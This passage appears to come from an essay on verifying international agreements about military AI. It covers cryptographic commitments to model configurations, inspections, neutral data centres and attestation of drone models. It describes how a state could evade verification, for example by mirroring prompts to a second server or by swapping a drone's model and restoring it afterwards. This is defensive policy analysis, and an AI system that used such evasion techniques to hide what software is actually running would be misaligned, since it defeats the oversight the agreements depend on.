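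If A were well prepared, it could still cheat by running the tested configuration on a second server, copying every prompt to it, and committing to that server's records. Nearly everything would be consistent because the records would accurately describe the second server. Only the officers' decisions might look odd. If the records showed advice to wait and the officers attacked, A could say that they had overruled the advice, which officers are allowed to do.

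The delay also leaves time for harm. If A left the officer's code out after 3 March, the system could run for 184 days before B opened the first bad record. At the earlier rate of 10,000 unconfirmed radar reports a year, it would process about 5,000 in that time. If it recommended an attack in 0.6% of those cases, about 30 recommendations could go to the weapons units without anyone confirming them. Discovering the violation in September might deter another one, but it would be too late to prevent a war that had started in March.

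A and B could reduce this danger by setting different delays for different records. B needs the hourly measurements, which contain no intelligence or military plans, to learn whether *m* equalled *r*. A could open them after a week, perhaps with the chip identities hidden, and keep the prompts and answers closed for six months. B would then have learned about the missing code by about 10 March.

The agreement should also cover lost records. A could claim in September that a disk failure had destroyed the salts for March, so that nobody could open that month's commitments. The simplest rule would be to treat lost salts as a violation. A could guard against accidental loss by storing encrypted copies of the records and salts in the neutral facility. Harack and colleagues note that the full records can sit on ordinary storage, since the prover is responsible for producing data that matches the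 commitments.

### Sending inspectors in

Inspectors could remove much of the delay by bringing the nonce to the machine. B's inspector would carry the number in a sealed envelope, open the envelope in front of the server and type the number in. A small checking device, chosen at random like the nuclear inspectors' information barriers, would verify the report and show the inspector only a green or red light. The answer would arrive within seconds, so B could enforce a deadline again, and the inspector could follow the cables to the officers' screens. The inspector could also bring equipment to time a challenge that requires the model's weights, if researchers ever design one, because the signal would only have to cross a room.

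Visits would be rare, though. If inspectors came at random times, four times a year on average, the chance of a visit during A's two-week violation would be only about 14%. The chance of catching the violation could be even lower, because an inspector has to pass several gates to enter a military headquarters, and A could restart the server with the tested configuration in the meantime. The visits would work better if the inspector could also read a protected log of every model loaded since the previous visit.

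Assessors' memories are another problem because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a state can verifiably wipe a computer's memory but not a person's. They consider barring assessors who see sensitive data from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, assessors might have to live and work in isolated places for years, which Harack and colleagues think would be unworkable in most cases. They also suggest that assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their service and do less sensitive work while the restrictions last.

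As a milder precedent, Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. A could arrange something similar for the code that waits for the officer, since the inspector would learn little that was useful in a war. Letting inspectors into a room containing A's live command system would be much harder.

### Loading the system under joint supervision

The states could do most of the inspection before the server enters the secret building. Harack and colleagues propose a hardware verification facility that both sides guard, where their engineers examine equipment together so that each team can watch the other. Taking turns wouldn't normally work, because whichever side went second could tamper with the server after the other had examined it.

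At the facility, the two teams would examine the new server, load the agreed configuration, confirm that its hash is *r*, and close the server in a tamper-evident enclosure. A would then take the server to a site it keeps secret from B, and would have to bring it back to the facility for any hardware change. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest at the beginning and to return later for repairs, random checks and specific suspicions.

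For larger systems, they suggest putting a small data centre in an ordinary shipping container. The teams would inspect the container, seal it and fit it with sensors, and A could then move it anywhere. B would receive a continuous stream of data showing that nobody had opened it. If contact failed for longer than an agreed number of seconds, A would have to bring the container back for another inspection.

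The continuous stream conflicts with an air gap because A would have to let data leave a classified site at all hours, through equipment that its rival, B, had helped to design. If A stored the data inside the container instead, B would learn about a break-in only when someone opened the records. A also couldn't repair failed components on the spot, so each container would need spare capacity. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and doubt that armed forces would accept very detailed commitments.

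They describe a less intrusive use for the containers. Two states might care more about who is developing more powerful AI than about who is using it. They could agree to develop AI only in large data centres at known locations and to use containers only for running finished models. Each state could then monitor the other's development sites, and attack them in a war. Some of each state's hidden containers would probably survive a surprise attack, so the other would have less reason to strike first. The agreement wouldn't solve B's problem with the command system, but B could accept much less detailed evidence from each container.

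### A neutral data centre

A's records and B's secret tests have to meet somewhere. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, in a third country, that both states inspect and guard. Nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each might keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if somebody attacked the building. For A's six-month-old records, the procedure could work like this:

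1. A delivers the encrypted records by courier and sends the decryption key separately. It encrypts that key so that only one particular machine in the data centre can open it.
2. B delivers its tests in the same way.
3. The machine compares A's records with the roots that B received six months earlier.
4. It runs the agreed checks and gives both states the result.
5. Staff from both states watch it delete the data.

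The checks could be slow and thorough, because nobody would be waiting for an answer. State A would reveal its records only to a machine it had helped to inspect. Harack and colleagues also suggest that all data leaving the building could require two decryption keys, one from each state, so that neither could read a stolen copy alone.

Harack and colleagues are unsure how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped facility, though an air gap seems natural for such a building. Cutting the cables is fairly easy, but it is much harder to show that no radio signal, sound or member of staff carries information out. The states also need information from inside to know that nobody has tampered with the computers. If the cameras and sensors are behind the air gap too, the states need a way to check those as well. Connected facilities can handle this more directly by allowing certain outgoing signals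 and examining them closely.

The same doubt applies to A's headquarters. A might say that its command network has no outside connection, so no other computer could be advising the officers. To check this, B would have to search the building for every possible link, then monitor the building through some link of its own. The air gap protects A's secrets from B, but B has to take its existence largely on trust.

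Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre of this kind. Harack and colleagues think construction could start now, although they know of no publicly available solution to some of the security problems. They regard whether such a building is possible as one of the main uncertainties in AI verification. Baker and colleagues also list small clusters that both sides can physically guard among the things states still need to build. Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't require the network to be connected to anything, so they suit A's headquarters unusually well.

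### Weapons and vehicles out of contact

Harack and colleagues divide the life of an AI-enabled weapon into developing the model, installing it in the device, and using the device. B might be able to watch the first two stages, but the third happens far from any inspector. A drone on a long mission or a submerged submarine may have no connection to B or even to its own headquarters.

The software update problem, in which a state (A) changes a device after its rival (B) has checked it, is worse for weapons than for servers. A could install a new model in a drone at any airfield, fly it without B receiving any report during the flight, and then put the old model back. If the agreement banned updates, A's drones would keep known faults and fall behind B's countermeasures. If it allowed updates only under joint supervision, A might be unable to install them every month. For example, if A had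 500 drones and a joint facility could handle ten a day, each update would take 50 days.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to identify the installed model without letting B copy it from a captured drone. In a joint facility, the teams first confirm that the model's hash is *r*. The drone then encrypts the model with a private key, *k*, that never leaves its hardware, and the teams record the hash of the encrypted file:

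E = Encrypt(*k*, model)

f = H(E)

B can't calculate *f* from *r*, or *r* from *f*, without *k*. It knows that they correspond to the same model only because its engineers watched the loading. If B later examines the drone, or finds its wreckage with the storage intact, it can hash the encrypted file and compare the result with *f*. A match would show that the drone still held the model from the joint facility, without revealing the model.

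The key could come from a physical unclonable function, which turns tiny random differences in a material into a number. If the material surrounded the chip, opening it would change the material and destroy the key. Another version would blow fuses after the model was installed, so that nobody could ever update or replace it. Harack and colleagues don't know whether an enclosure made of such material could survive ordinary use, since heat or vibration might deform it and disable the weapon. They aren't aware that anyone has built the necessary hardware, and their most optimistic estimate is that it would take several years of focused work.

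B could also ask for evidence of what the weapon can do, rather than which model it contains. A might show that the AI has no electrical path to the trigger, or that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy. These checks rely on hardware, which A can't change as quickly as software. But a remote computer could still send the order to fire, and an inspector who examined the wiring would learn a lot about the weapon. According to Harack and colleagues, nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an opponent devise a countermeasure.

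Another option is to build rules into the chip. Consumer GPS receivers already shut down above certain speeds and altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. A similar chip could block forbidden operations, but the checks would use computing power that a weapon may not have to spare. The checks would also have to be stored in the device, where A could study them and find ways around them. Few armed forces would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle.

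Delayed disclosure needs the least new technology. Each weapon would log its decisions and, whenever it had contact, send cryptographic commitments to the log's contents in daily or weekly bundles. A would reveal the log after the war, perhaps years later. A drone that flies for a day could probably store enough data, but a device that operates alone for months might not. The checks would also have to cover whether an attack was lawful, which is much harder to express in software than whether two hashes match. If people made that judgement instead, they would learn about A's operations, staff and equipment.

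These difficulties explain why Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as limited at best. Evidence that would convince a rival would often also help it defeat the weapon. International discussions have meanwhile moved towards measures that each state adopts for itself. Each state interprets the rules and applies them to its own weapons, and other states can see very little of how it does this.
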